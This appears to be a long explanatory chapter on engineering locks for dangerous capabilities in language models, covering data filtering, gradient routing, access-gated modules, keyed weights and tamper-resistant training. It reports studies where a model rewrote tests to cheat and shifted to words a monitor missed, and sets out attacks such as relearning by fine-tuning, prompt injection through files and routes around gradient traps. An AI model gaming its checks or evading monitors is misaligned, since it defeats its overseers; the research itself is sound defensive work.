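A filtered model lacks dangerous knowledge but can still use it when it appears in the input. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the input. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model connected to a search engine can always retrieve such information if it is on the public web.

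How serious this weakness is depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for a document can also read it without the model, so the model may offer little extra help. That seems right for a model that only finds the relevant sentence, but it is less reassuring for one that can combine twenty papers into a working plan. The 6.9-billion-weight models were too weak to test that second case. The developer of a closed model could even use the weakness to give trusted users access to the capability, by connecting a filtered model to a restricted library only for them.

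Circuit breaking covers this gap, since models with it failed the questions even when the answer was in the input. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking held up best across the range of attacks. But when O'Brien and colleagues first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combination. This is probably because fine-tuning disables the circuit breaking, and the abstracts then provide the information that the filter removed.

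The two layers have different weaknesses, as Sandia's independence principle requires, so in an accident the combination would fail only if both weaknesses were hit. That could happen at the hospital without an attacker if the contractor's retraining weakened the circuit breaking in March and then, in June, someone pasted in a paper on making a virus more infectious. An attacker can deliberately do one after the other.

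### Collecting a capability in one place

Filtering is permanent, so the hospital's security staff could never use a flaw-finding ability that the developer had filtered out. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) keeps the knowledge but controls where in the model it ends up.

During training, a computer compares the model's prediction with the real text and works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. This number is the gradient, *g*. In the simplest form of training, the computer then adjusts each weight *w* by

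*w* ← *w* − *η m g*

where *η* is a small step size and *m* is normally 1. Gradient routing sets *m* to 0 for chosen weights on chosen pieces of text. The text then cannot change those weights, and whatever the model learns from it has to go elsewhere.

Cloud and colleagues removed capabilities by adding neurons to the model, routing the learning from unwanted text towards those neurons, and deleting them after training. In their largest test, on a model with 700 million weights, they routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", into a reserved region.

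Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking. They set aside a small part of every layer and sorted the training text into three groups, each with its own rule:

| Training text | State of the reserved part | Weights that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | On | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as safe | Set to zero | Everything except the reserved part |
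| Unlabelled | On | All |

The rule for safe text trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved part. Otherwise it might rely on that part for ordinary tasks and break when the developer removed it. After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero, which erases what the model learned there.

Shilov and colleagues tried this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on the English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads (the parts that relate words to each other) and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. They compared the result with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general performance, Selective Gradient Masking left the model with less knowledge of biology than either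 filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter, because the model had been trained on those articles.

To see whether the biology was really gone, they fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 13 million |
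| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

The biology articles made up about 137 million of the 3.7 billion training tokens (3.7%). An attacker needed about two-thirds as much biology text to revive the capability, which suggests that little of it remained. With RMU, an attacker needed less than a tenth of the original amount.

The model trained with Selective Gradient Masking needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance, and being slightly weaker overall may explain some of its resistance to relearning. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, and the two ended up relearning at about the same rate. They also expect the method, like filtering, to be less effective when the input supplies the missing information.

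### Modules that can be switched off

Selective Gradient Masking gives the developer one removable part. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built models with several, using a method they call gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. In each layer of the model, a large core block handles general knowledge, and a much smaller module handles each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

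*h*(out) = Σ *mᵢ Eᵢ*(*h*(in))

where *h*(in) is what the layer receives, *E*₁ is the core, *E*₂, *E*₃ and so on are the modules, and each *mᵢ* is an indicator that is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). The core's indicator is always 1. If the virology module's indicator is 0, that module adds nothing to the sum, and the model runs as though the module did not exist.

In training, each batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module. It always changes the module, and it changes the core with a probability that the developer chooses. A higher probability makes the model better at virology but lets more virology into the core. In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues set it to 0.5, so about half of the sensitive batches also changed the core. General text always changes the core, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on so that the core learns to work with or without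 the modules.

The GRAM experiments used a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The model's score on a subject is the fraction of training an ordinary model needed to perform equally well. A score of 0.6 matches the ordinary model 60% of the way through training, and a score of 1 matches it fully trained. GRAM came close to the results of training a separate model on filtered data for each combination of subjects. Covering five combinations took one training run instead of five. The modules also worked well together, so keeping or removing each of the four gives 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations.

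A model can still score well above zero on a topic after that topic's module is switched off, because predicting a story about aliens, for example, mostly requires knowing English. In an earlier test on children's stories, a model scored about 0.61 on a topic with its module off, and a model trained without that topic scored about the same, at 0.65.

Roland and colleagues then repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed capabilities more thoroughly in larger models. The researchers suspect that small models learn mostly general language from any text, while larger ones also learn the specialised content, which is the part that a filter or a module can take away.

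They tested relearning too, but with only about 500,000 tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. They say this models a limited adversary and expect that more effort would restore part of the capability. They used the same number of tokens for every model size, so the amount shrank relative to the training data as the models grew. This may partly explain why larger models resisted relearning better.

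A simpler design did nearly as well. It trains the core only on filtered text, then freezes it and trains a small add-on for each sensitive subject. Isolation is stronger because the core never trains on the dangerous text if the labels are right. The add-ons matched GRAM when labels were accurate, but they interfered with each other when several were on at once and did much worse when labels were missing.

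### Text with the wrong label

Filtering and routing both depend on recognising the dangerous text. Among hundreds of millions of documents, some dangerous ones will be missed, and a few may be enough for a model to learn the capability. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from scraps of French in English web pages, although its developers had tried to train it only on English.

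Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, hiding the medical phrases in a text and keeping the rest. The resulting model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. But even the best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time, and deliberately adding slightly more errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

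Routing handles missing labels better. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model did about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had in effect leaked into the rest of the model. When Roland and colleagues left half of all their training data unlabelled, scores on the switched-off subjects averaged 0.60 with GRAM, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the add-ons.

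Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. Once labelled examples have built up features for a topic such as virology in the reserved part, those features also help to predict unlabelled text on that topic. The model then makes fewer errors on that text, so training changes the other weights less. In one test, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal activations, and related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position.

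The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients in their bilingual model and found that unlabelled Spanish text did mainly change the reserved weights. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, did not see as clear a separation in exploratory tests and call their evidence for absorption weak. If routing works for some other reason, developers know less about when it will stop working, so routing does worse on the test of whether they can predict a limit's behaviour from understanding how it works.

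The missing labels in the Spanish test were scattered at random, but a real classifier tends to miss the same sort of thing every time. Ward and colleagues studied this harder case. In one of their toy tasks, a small model earned extra reward for padding its answers with words like "actually" or "indeed", and the monitor meant to catch this never flagged "indeed". When the researchers penalised every answer the monitor caught, the model switched to "indeed". When they instead routed the caught answers into a removable part and later deleted it, the padding mostly disappeared, including "indeed".

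Ward and colleagues had similar success with a model of 8 billion weights that learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles by rewriting the tests that checked its answers. Before they deleted the removable part, the model replaced the test with a trivial one on up to 38% of attempts, and afterwards it hardly cheated. They warn that the method fails if what the removable part learns from the caught cases does not carry over to the missed ones. They also added the part to a model that had already finished pretraining, so deleting it removes a habit from later training but leaves the model's earlier knowledge in place.

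### Knowledge that harmless work also needs

A bomb's capsule had no other function, so the crew lost only time by removing it. Dangerous biological knowledge is harder to separate. Cloud and colleagues note that much of what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and that removing a capability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge. When they deleted the virology region from their 700-million-weight model, its error rose by 1.69 on virology-related text and by 1.94 on general text. A short repair on general text reversed most of this. After the repair and a brief attempt to retrain virology, error was still 0.18 higher on virology-related text but only 0.03 higher on general text, so the lasting loss was mostly in virology, as intended.

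Glarou and Jaggi measured the overlap between neighbouring subjects. In their largest model, suppressing medicine raised the error by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology questions and 0.16 on general questions. Biologists would notice the difference, and a developer would have to decide whether it is acceptable.

Finding flaws and writing good code require overlapping skills, which is a problem for routing as well as for filtering. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on cybersecurity research papers and tested how well the model predicted more such papers. A hospital model with that module switched off might have little knowledge of published attacks but still be good at spotting a missing length check in pump code, because the core could learn that skill from ordinary code. Nobody has yet shown that routing can separate the ability to find a flaw from the ability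 to fix one.

Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier removes text *about* medicine, whereas an ideal filter would remove whatever text makes a model better at medicine, which is not always the same text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise facts, which come from a small share of documents. It does poorly against tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can show without special knowledge.

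### Small models

All these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that worry governments. Selective Gradient Masking's results on biology come from a model with 254 million weights. GRAM's largest model had 5 billion, and Roland and colleagues trained only one copy of it. The *Deep Ignorance* models were larger, but the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered one reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, so there was limited knowledge to remove. Most of the other studies measured how well a model predicts text, which is weak evidence of whether it could guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

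The trends so far are encouraging. Filtering had more effect on larger models in the experiments of Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues, and leakage in the bilingual test fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful that a user supplies. A very strong model might also work out missing facts from the general science that the filter leaves in. These experiments couldn't test that possibility because none of the models was capable enough.

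Companies train a pretrained model at length to turn it into an assistant, and Roland and colleagues also do not know whether this later training would preserve or erode the separation between modules.

### Deleted or switched off

A developer who has built a removable part can delete it before releasing the weights. Anyone who downloads the model is then in roughly the same position as with a filtered one, and has to find the relevant text and teach the model the subject. The same training run also gives the developer a complete version to keep for trusted customers. In the hospital example, the contractor would receive the version without flaw-finding, and appointment letters could not restore that ability.

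If the module stays in the model but is switched off, the capability is still off by default. Unlike refusal training, this protection does not depend on recognising a bad request. However badly the garbled log file confused the model, the module would stay off as long as the file could not reach the setting that controls it.

A GRAM module that is switched off still contains the whole capability. Roland and colleagues found that gradually turning a module up from 0 to 1 restores full performance in its subject and leaves the core's performance unchanged. A strong link in a warhead opens only after 24 correct events in the right order, while a GRAM module needs only one indicator to change from 0 to 1, which a mistyped configuration file could do. The layer formula includes no check on who changed the indicator or why, so that check has to be made outside it.

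## Can a capability be locked until an authorised signal arrives?

A GRAM module has a gate but no check on who opens it. A warhead's strong link has both, following Sandia's principle of incompatibility. An AI developer who wants the same protection has to decide where the signal comes from, what checks it, and what the model can still do when no signal arrives.

### A password in the prompt

The easiest place for the signal is the prompt, the text that the model receives. The hospital could tell its model to look for software flaws only if a request contains a secret phrase, or only if it comes from the security team. But a language model processes its instructions, the user's request and any attached files as one sequence of tokens, so a log file containing the words "the security team has approved this" reaches the model by the same route as a real approval. Britain's National Cyber Security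 Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

Telephone companies once had the same problem. Their network carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so people could operate the switches by whistling into the phone (Schneier on Security, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, 2024). They fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

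Developers mark which parts of a prompt come from the user and which come from elsewhere, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models identify the speaker more by writing style than by these markers. A claim of authority in the prompt is therefore a weak safeguard, like the 28-volt motor in the early bombs, which ran on the same supply as everything else in the aircraft.

A long random password is a better unlock signal than a claim of authority, since a garbled file is very unlikely to contain it. The weakness is in how the model learns to respond to it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such locks to test whether safety evaluators could uncover an ability that a model was hiding. They fine-tuned each model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password,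 and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. For coding, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write programs as badly as one with 1 billion when the password was missing.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to bring back most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some locked with different passwords. If the researchers had no good examples but could tell good answers from bad ones, rewarding the good ones often worked too. Fine-tuning on poor examples recovered less of the ability.

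The lock was only a learned habit of answering badly, and as with a refusal, the underlying ability was intact. The hospital's contractor might break the lock by accident by training the model on a few thousand competently written letters, since these are also examples of answering well without a password. Nobody has tested this. The lock also does badly on Brewer's check for stored signals, which is to ask what would have to change if the signal changed. Changing the password means retraining the model, so the weights must hold some information about the old one.

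### Taking the signal out of the text

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) unlocks features according to the customer's account instead of a password, because customers can share passwords. It is designed for chatbot companies that want to sell features such as mathematics or coding separately. For each feature the customer has not bought, the company attaches an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse requests for that feature. To make the refusals robust, He and colleagues trained each adapter while disturbing the model's internal activations in whatever way most encouraged it to answer.

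Locked features scored zero in ordinary tests, and performance on unlocked ones fell by at most 7%. Automated attacks that searched for a persuasive prompt succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with up to 97% against a password lock. When He and colleagues simply added several adapters together, the model refused everything and repeated "Sorry, sorry", so they limited the combined strength to about that of the strongest single adapter.

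This lock resists clever prompts well, but it fails open. The underlying model has every feature, and the adapters take features away. If a software fault stops an adapter from attaching, the customer gets the unrestricted model.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a system designed to protect personal details in an organisation's private data. One adapter is trained on the full data and another on a version with the personal details masked. The organisation's key is a single token that is not in the model's public vocabulary, so an outsider cannot type it. A small network reads the first position after the start of the prompt and chooses the full-data adapter if the correct key is there, or the masked one if the key is missing or wrong.

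Nothing after the key in the prompt can affect the network's choice, because in these models the activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones. The developers can also check every ordinary token in the key's position, which would be impossible for whole prompts. When Shaaban and Elmahallawy increased the number of sampled answers in an extraction test from 500 to 15,000, the number of personal details recovered with the key rose from 3 to 46, while the number recovered without it never exceeded 3. A stolen key works until the organisation replaces it, which doesn't require retraining the model or the adapters.

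### Limiting what the model can compute

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, argue that access control should limit which internal calculations a request can reach instead of relying on refusals. They borrow the principle of least privilege from computer security, which is to give each user only the access that a task needs. Their method rewrites a large table of weights *W* as a sum of simpler pieces and uses only the first *g* of them:

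*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*(*g*)*a*(*g*)

where each *b* is a column of numbers and each *a* a row. A lower *g* leaves out the later pieces, so the model can do less on that request. The operator can restore them for the next one.

In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) used this method to give different users different limits within one model. They distinguish a gate, which removes an ability, from a filter, which leaves the ability intact and withholds the answers. To tell which they had built, they trained a simple program to read the right answer from the model's internal activations. For biology, the result was much closer to a gate, since the gap between what the program could read and what the model answered was 13% of the gap a pure filter would produce.

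But the limits were weak. Vanagas and colleagues searched for settings using half of their test questions, then measured the best ones on the other half. On those new questions, the drop in dangerous biology and chemistry knowledge was at most half as large. For cybersecurity, they found no setting that worked without making the model's general text prediction more than 10% worse, and the closest candidate did not reduce cybersecurity scores on the new questions at all. This is a problem for the hospital, whose dangerous ability is in cybersecurity. It also fits the difficulty, described earlier, of separating flaw-finding from ordinary programming. But the model had only 1.7 billion weights, and a developer who plans for separation from the start of training may do better.

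### Private experts behind a mask

Among locks for models on a developer's own servers, the one in *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) most resembles a strong link. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and runs only the *k* with the highest scores. Huang and Singh added a separate pool of private experts to two layers of a finished model and trained only that pool. In those layers, each request uses either the original public experts or the private ones, and the router does not control which.

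The decision comes from trusted metadata, a record that the operator's software attaches to the request outside the prompt. Let τ be 1 if the record authorises private access and 0 otherwise. Each expert *e* then gets a mask value:

- *m*(*e*) = 0 if τ = 1 and *e* is private, or if τ = 0 and *e* is public;
- *m*(*e*) = −∞ in every other case.

The software adds the mask *m*(*e*) to the router's score *z*(*e*) before it picks the top *k*. Suppose the router scores a private expert at 9 and the best public one at 2. On a denied request, the private expert's total is 9 − ∞ = −∞, so it ranks below every public expert. A prompt can influence the router's scores, but adding −∞ to any finite score still gives −∞.

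The lock also fails closed. The software grants access only if the record has the right field and that field is set to the logical value "true". It denies access if the record is missing, if the field has the wrong name, or if the value is a number, a list or the word "true" stored as text. It also checks the cache, where models save intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. Without that check, a denied request could reuse results that the private experts had computed for someone else.

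The lock still shares a weakness with GRAM's indicators, because its checks produce a single value that a mistaken setting could also produce. In a strong link, the same part recognises the signal and moves the gate, so there is no simple "open" command in between that a fault could produce.

### Three separate claims

Huang and Singh distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Non-execution: a denied request runs no private expert.
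- Isolated training: training changed the private experts and nothing else.
- Added ability: the private experts make the model better at stated tasks.

Huang and Singh used 64 scenarios to test whether a private expert would run after access was denied. In some, the user told the model to ignore the denial or posed as an administrator. Others used missing or malformed records, mixed allowed and denied requests in one batch, or offered a denied request the cache from an allowed one. The scenarios produced 96 denials, and no private expert ran in any of them. Because the routing software's log might have been wrong, they also attached separate monitors to all 32 private experts in the main model. The monitors' counts matched the log exactly.

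On their own, 96 denials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3%. The mask is better evidence because it explains why a private expert cannot run, provided the software applies the formula correctly. That is close to the kind of understanding the fourth test requires.

A comparison with an ordinary adapter shows why the researchers counted executions instead of looking only at answers. They trained an adapter of almost the same size on the same data and put it behind a switch. With the switch off, parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times over 200 test items, or about 0.04% as often as with it on. Yet the model scored 72.0% on one benchmark with the adapter on and 54.7% with it off, so the switch would have passed a test based on answers alone. A more carefully written switch might reduce the executions to zero.

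Huang and Singh tested isolated training by comparing a digital fingerprint of the frozen weights before and after. The fingerprint was identical in all three training runs of the main model, while all 32 private experts had changed.

The evidence for added ability is mixed. All the tasks involved using software tools, such as calling the right function with the right inputs:

| Model and test | Public experts | Private experts |
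|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, tasks like its training data | 56% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, outside benchmark | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, sealed benchmark | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, tasks like its training data | 9% | 36% |

The researchers opened the sealed benchmark only once, after fixing every choice about the model and the analysis. Its 160 problems had more complicated constraints. The private experts solved 23 of them, and the public experts solved 24. The lock worked perfectly on this benchmark, but it protected nothing of value because the private experts had learned nothing useful for these problems.

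The fact that the private experts did not run does not show that the public model lacks the ability. In the same table, the main model got 56% right on tasks like those in the training data with every private expert shut out. Only two layers have private pools, and a denied request still uses the rest of the model, including whatever it learned in its original training. The lock controls only the extra 5 percentage points. Huang and Singh warn against presenting a denial as proof that a user cannot get the underlying ability.

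For the hospital, adding private flaw-finding experts to a model that already finds flaws well would therefore lock up only the improvement. The public part has to be weak at the task first, for example because the developer filtered its training data. A mask could then provide the check that GRAM's modules lack. Nobody has yet tested that combination on a dangerous ability.

### A secret key for open weights

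All the locks that take the signal out of the text depend on an operator who runs the model for other people. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, tried to build a lock into weights that anyone can download. Their *tiered language models* hold two models in a single set of weights. The weights give the public model when used as released. A secret key lists pairs of components, such as two neurons in different layers, and swapping the components in each pair produces the private model. The swaps move about 5% of the weights without changing their values.

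Rearranging an ordinary model would ruin it, so the developer has to train for both arrangements from the start:

1. During pretraining on public text, the model practises in both arrangements. The movable weights learn only from the private arrangement, so the public one learns to rely on the rest.
2. The developer then freezes the other weights and trains the movable ones on private data, using the private arrangement. A penalty discourages any change in the public model's behaviour.

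El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights. The larger model's private arrangement learned Spanish, while its public one made no progress. When they taught the larger model to follow instructions instead, the private arrangement's win rate on a standard test rose above 85%, while the public one's was about 15%. In the smaller model, the private arrangement memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly, and the public one could not recall any. Pretraining the private arrangement on one step in 20 kept the extra computation to about 5%.

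This key is much harder to produce by accident than a Boolean value. For the larger model it is about 13 kilobytes, or roughly 104,000 bits, compared with the 24 events that open a strong link. It also meets Sandia's rule that the weapon must not contain its own signal, provided nobody can work out the key from the weights.

El Feghali and colleagues tested three ways of getting round it, all on the biographies:

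- They fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies to see whether the other half would surface, as abilities do in password-locked models. None did, even after 100 passes through the data.
- They applied part of the key. Recall stayed near zero until they had more than 90% of the swaps.
- They looked for the movable weights by their size. Private training leaves a trace, and a simple detector found many of them, but this does not reveal which ones to swap.

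The fine-tuning result suggests that training on appointment letters would not accidentally open the lock. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who wants a general skill instead of a secret fact. An attacker could not find the invented biographies anywhere else, but could teach the public model Spanish without the key by training it on Spanish text. At best, the lock makes this as hard as teaching Spanish to a filtered model.

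The partial-key test also used random portions of the key and counted correct answers. A real attacker might try one swap at a time and track a finer measure, such as small changes in how well the model predicts related text. El Feghali and colleagues did not test this kind of search, and they note that they have no cryptographic proof of security. A leaked key would be worse than a leaked password on a company's server, because it would unlock every downloaded copy and nobody could revoke it.

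### Who has to be trusted

In security engineering, the *trusted computing base* of a guarantee is the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for it to hold. For the masked experts, Huang and Singh include the service that identifies users, the software that turns permissions into masks, the routing code, the cache controls, and the signed records showing which weights are in use. A fault or an intruder in any of these can defeat the lock. Huang and Singh also require separate permission checks for any tools the model can operate, because a model denied the masked experts can still do harm if it has a working login to the pump network.

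The lock also does not protect against authorised users, who can pass the private experts' answers to people without access. Vanagas and colleagues show that users who pool their answers have at least the combined access of the group.

None of these designs takes away the power of someone who controls the machine:

| Lock | Without a valid signal | What someone who controls the machine can do |
|---|---|---|
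| Password in the prompt | Weak answers | Fine-tune on a few good examples |
| Refusal adapters | Refusals | Leave the adapters off |
| Keyed adapters | Answers from the masked adapter | Load the other adapter directly |
| Reduced weights | A weaker model | Restore the missing pieces |
| Masked experts | Public experts only | Set τ to 1 |
| Secret rearrangement | Public model only | Search for the key, or teach the ability again |

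The secret rearrangement is the only one of these methods designed for an untrusted computer, but it too depends on trust once an authorised customer has used the key. The unlocked weights are then on the customer's machine, and anyone with access to them can save a copy that works without the key.

Unlike a warhead's strong link, which is inside a guarded weapon, a mask is a line of software that an administrator can edit. Tamper-responding hardware, discussed later, could reduce the number of people able to edit it. On a developer's own servers, the lock is as trustworthy as the staff and systems that run it. If the hospital runs the model itself and gives the contractor administrator rights, the contractor can open the lock, regardless of what the identity service has on record.

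## Can a model be made to break when its weights are tampered with?

A warhead's weak link works even after every signal check has failed, because a bomb with a melted capacitor can't detonate however much current reaches it. The locks on AI capabilities described so far have no such backup. Anyone who controls the machine can fine-tune the weights, and if the limit fails before the model's other abilities do, they have a working model with the dangerous ability. An AI weak link would ensure that any fine-tuning that removes the limit also ruins the abilities that make the model useful.

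Some researchers try to stop a model from learning the harmful task, however hard an attacker trains it. Others allow the learning but tie it to a loss of general ability, so the attacker ends up with a model that can't write a sentence. The second approach is closer to what a melting capacitor does, though it grew out of the first.

### Blocking the harmful lesson

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "self-destructing model", although the models do not literally destroy themselves. The aim was to make a model no better than random weights as a starting point for one harmful task, while keeping it useful for others. An attacker pursuing the harmful task would then gain nothing by downloading the model.

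Henderson and colleagues tested this method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender, with all pronouns changed to "they" or "their". At each training step, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on the blocked task, as an attacker would, and then adjusted the original weights so that such a copy would do worse at it. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to keep an attacker's results close to those of a random model, even when the attacker trained for up to 1,000 steps. They warned that people might trust the method too much, and expected attackers to find ways around it.

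Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended this approach to large language models with a method called TAR. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles its knowledge of biological weapons. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for several steps, using an attack chosen at random from a set.
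2. Measure how much of the dangerous knowledge the copy has recovered.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the attacked copy would recover less, while keeping the original's performance on ordinary text.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × (average of *L*(resist) at attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *L*(retain) at θ

where *L* stands for a loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals.

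The results depended heavily on the choice of *L*(resist). When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell back, so this barely hindered an attacker who kept training. Training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better, and eventually hindered the simulated attacker at every step. They tested the finished models against up to 26 attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

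After a failed attack on TAR, the attacker still has a working model and can train it again with other settings. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting a model with random noise would make it perfectly tamper-resistant, but also useless. A self-destructing model, as the term was later used, is meant to turn into something like noise only after someone tampers with it.

### Setting the gradients against each other

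Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) developed the fullest version of this idea, called SEAM, in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. They argue that earlier defences make harmful fine-tuning harder but still possible, so an attacker can use more data or a higher learning rate (the size of each training step).

Fine-tuning changes the weights according to the gradient of the loss. Let *g*(h) be the gradient on harmful examples and *g*(b) the gradient on benign ones. An attacker moves the weights against *g*(h) to reduce the loss on harmful examples. If *g*(b) points the opposite way from *g*(h), the same movement increases the loss on benign examples, so the model gets worse at benign tasks.

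SEAM trains the model to have this property, using a loss with three terms:

*L* = *L*(unlearn) + α *L*(refuse) + β *L*(trap)

- *L*(trap) is the cosine of the angle between *g*(h) and *g*(b). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Minimising it turns the two gradients against each other.
- *L*(unlearn) is the harmful loss with its sign reversed, so minimising it makes the model worse at producing harmful answers. An attacker then has further to go, and the extra steps do more damage. The developers take a logarithm of this term to stop it from overwhelming everything else.
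- *L*(refuse) is the ordinary training loss on refusals. The developers give the harmful requests to another model, GPT-4o, and train their own model to produce its refusals.

Wang and colleagues used 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs and 4,000 ordinary ones, with α = 1 and β = 0.01. Training on the cosine directly would require calculating how each gradient changes as every weight changes, which takes too much computation for a large model. They instead estimated these changes by computing each gradient twice, at the current weights and at slightly different ones.

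Removing the terms one at a time showed what each did. Without the trap, an attack no longer damaged the model's general ability, and without unlearning, it did less damage. When the refusals were removed, the model fell to about the level of random guessing before any attack.

### One step of harmful training

Suppose both gradients have length 2, the cosine between them is −0.8, and the attacker takes one step with a learning rate of 0.01. The weights change by −0.01 *g*(h). To first order, which means ignoring any curvature, the change in a loss is its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

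- Harmful loss: −0.01 × (2 × 2) = −0.04
- Benign loss: −0.01 × (2 × 2 × −0.8) = +0.032

The attacker makes the model slightly better at giving harmful answers and worse at ordinary language by almost the same amount. If the cosine had been 0, the attacker could have made the same progress without making the model worse at ordinary language.

These figures hold only for the first step from the released weights, because that step changes the weights and therefore both gradients. SEAM's training set the cosine to −0.8 at the released weights, but nothing keeps it there as the attacker trains. If it drifts to 0 by the tenth step, the attacker can continue without doing further damage to the model. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the error in their gradient estimate, but not on how far from the released weights the coupling extends.

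An attacker can also avoid the immediate damage by using only the part of *g*(h) that is at right angles to *g*(b). With a cosine of −0.8, this part has length 2 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 1.2. A step along it reduces the harmful loss by 0.01 × 1.2² = 0.0144, about a third as much as a step along all of *g*(h), and leaves the benign loss unchanged to first order. Only a cosine of exactly −1 would prevent this.

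In practice the trap was harder to avoid than this suggests. Wang and colleagues tried attacks that added random noise to the gradient, trained on ordinary examples at the same time to protect general ability, or were designed to undo the opposition between the gradients. None produced a model that was both harmful and capable. Very slow training also failed. At a learning rate one-twentieth of the lowest in their main tests, the model had lost about a fifth of its general score after 12,500 steps and scored no better than guessing after 50,000. From these experiments, the coupling seems to extend well beyond the released weights on the routes tried, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

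### SEAM under weak and strong attacks

In the main test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. The harmfulness score comes from a classifier that rates the model's answers to harmful requests. The ability score is the average on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, where guessing gives roughly 25%. The figures after an attack are averages over 20 runs:

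| Learning rate | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

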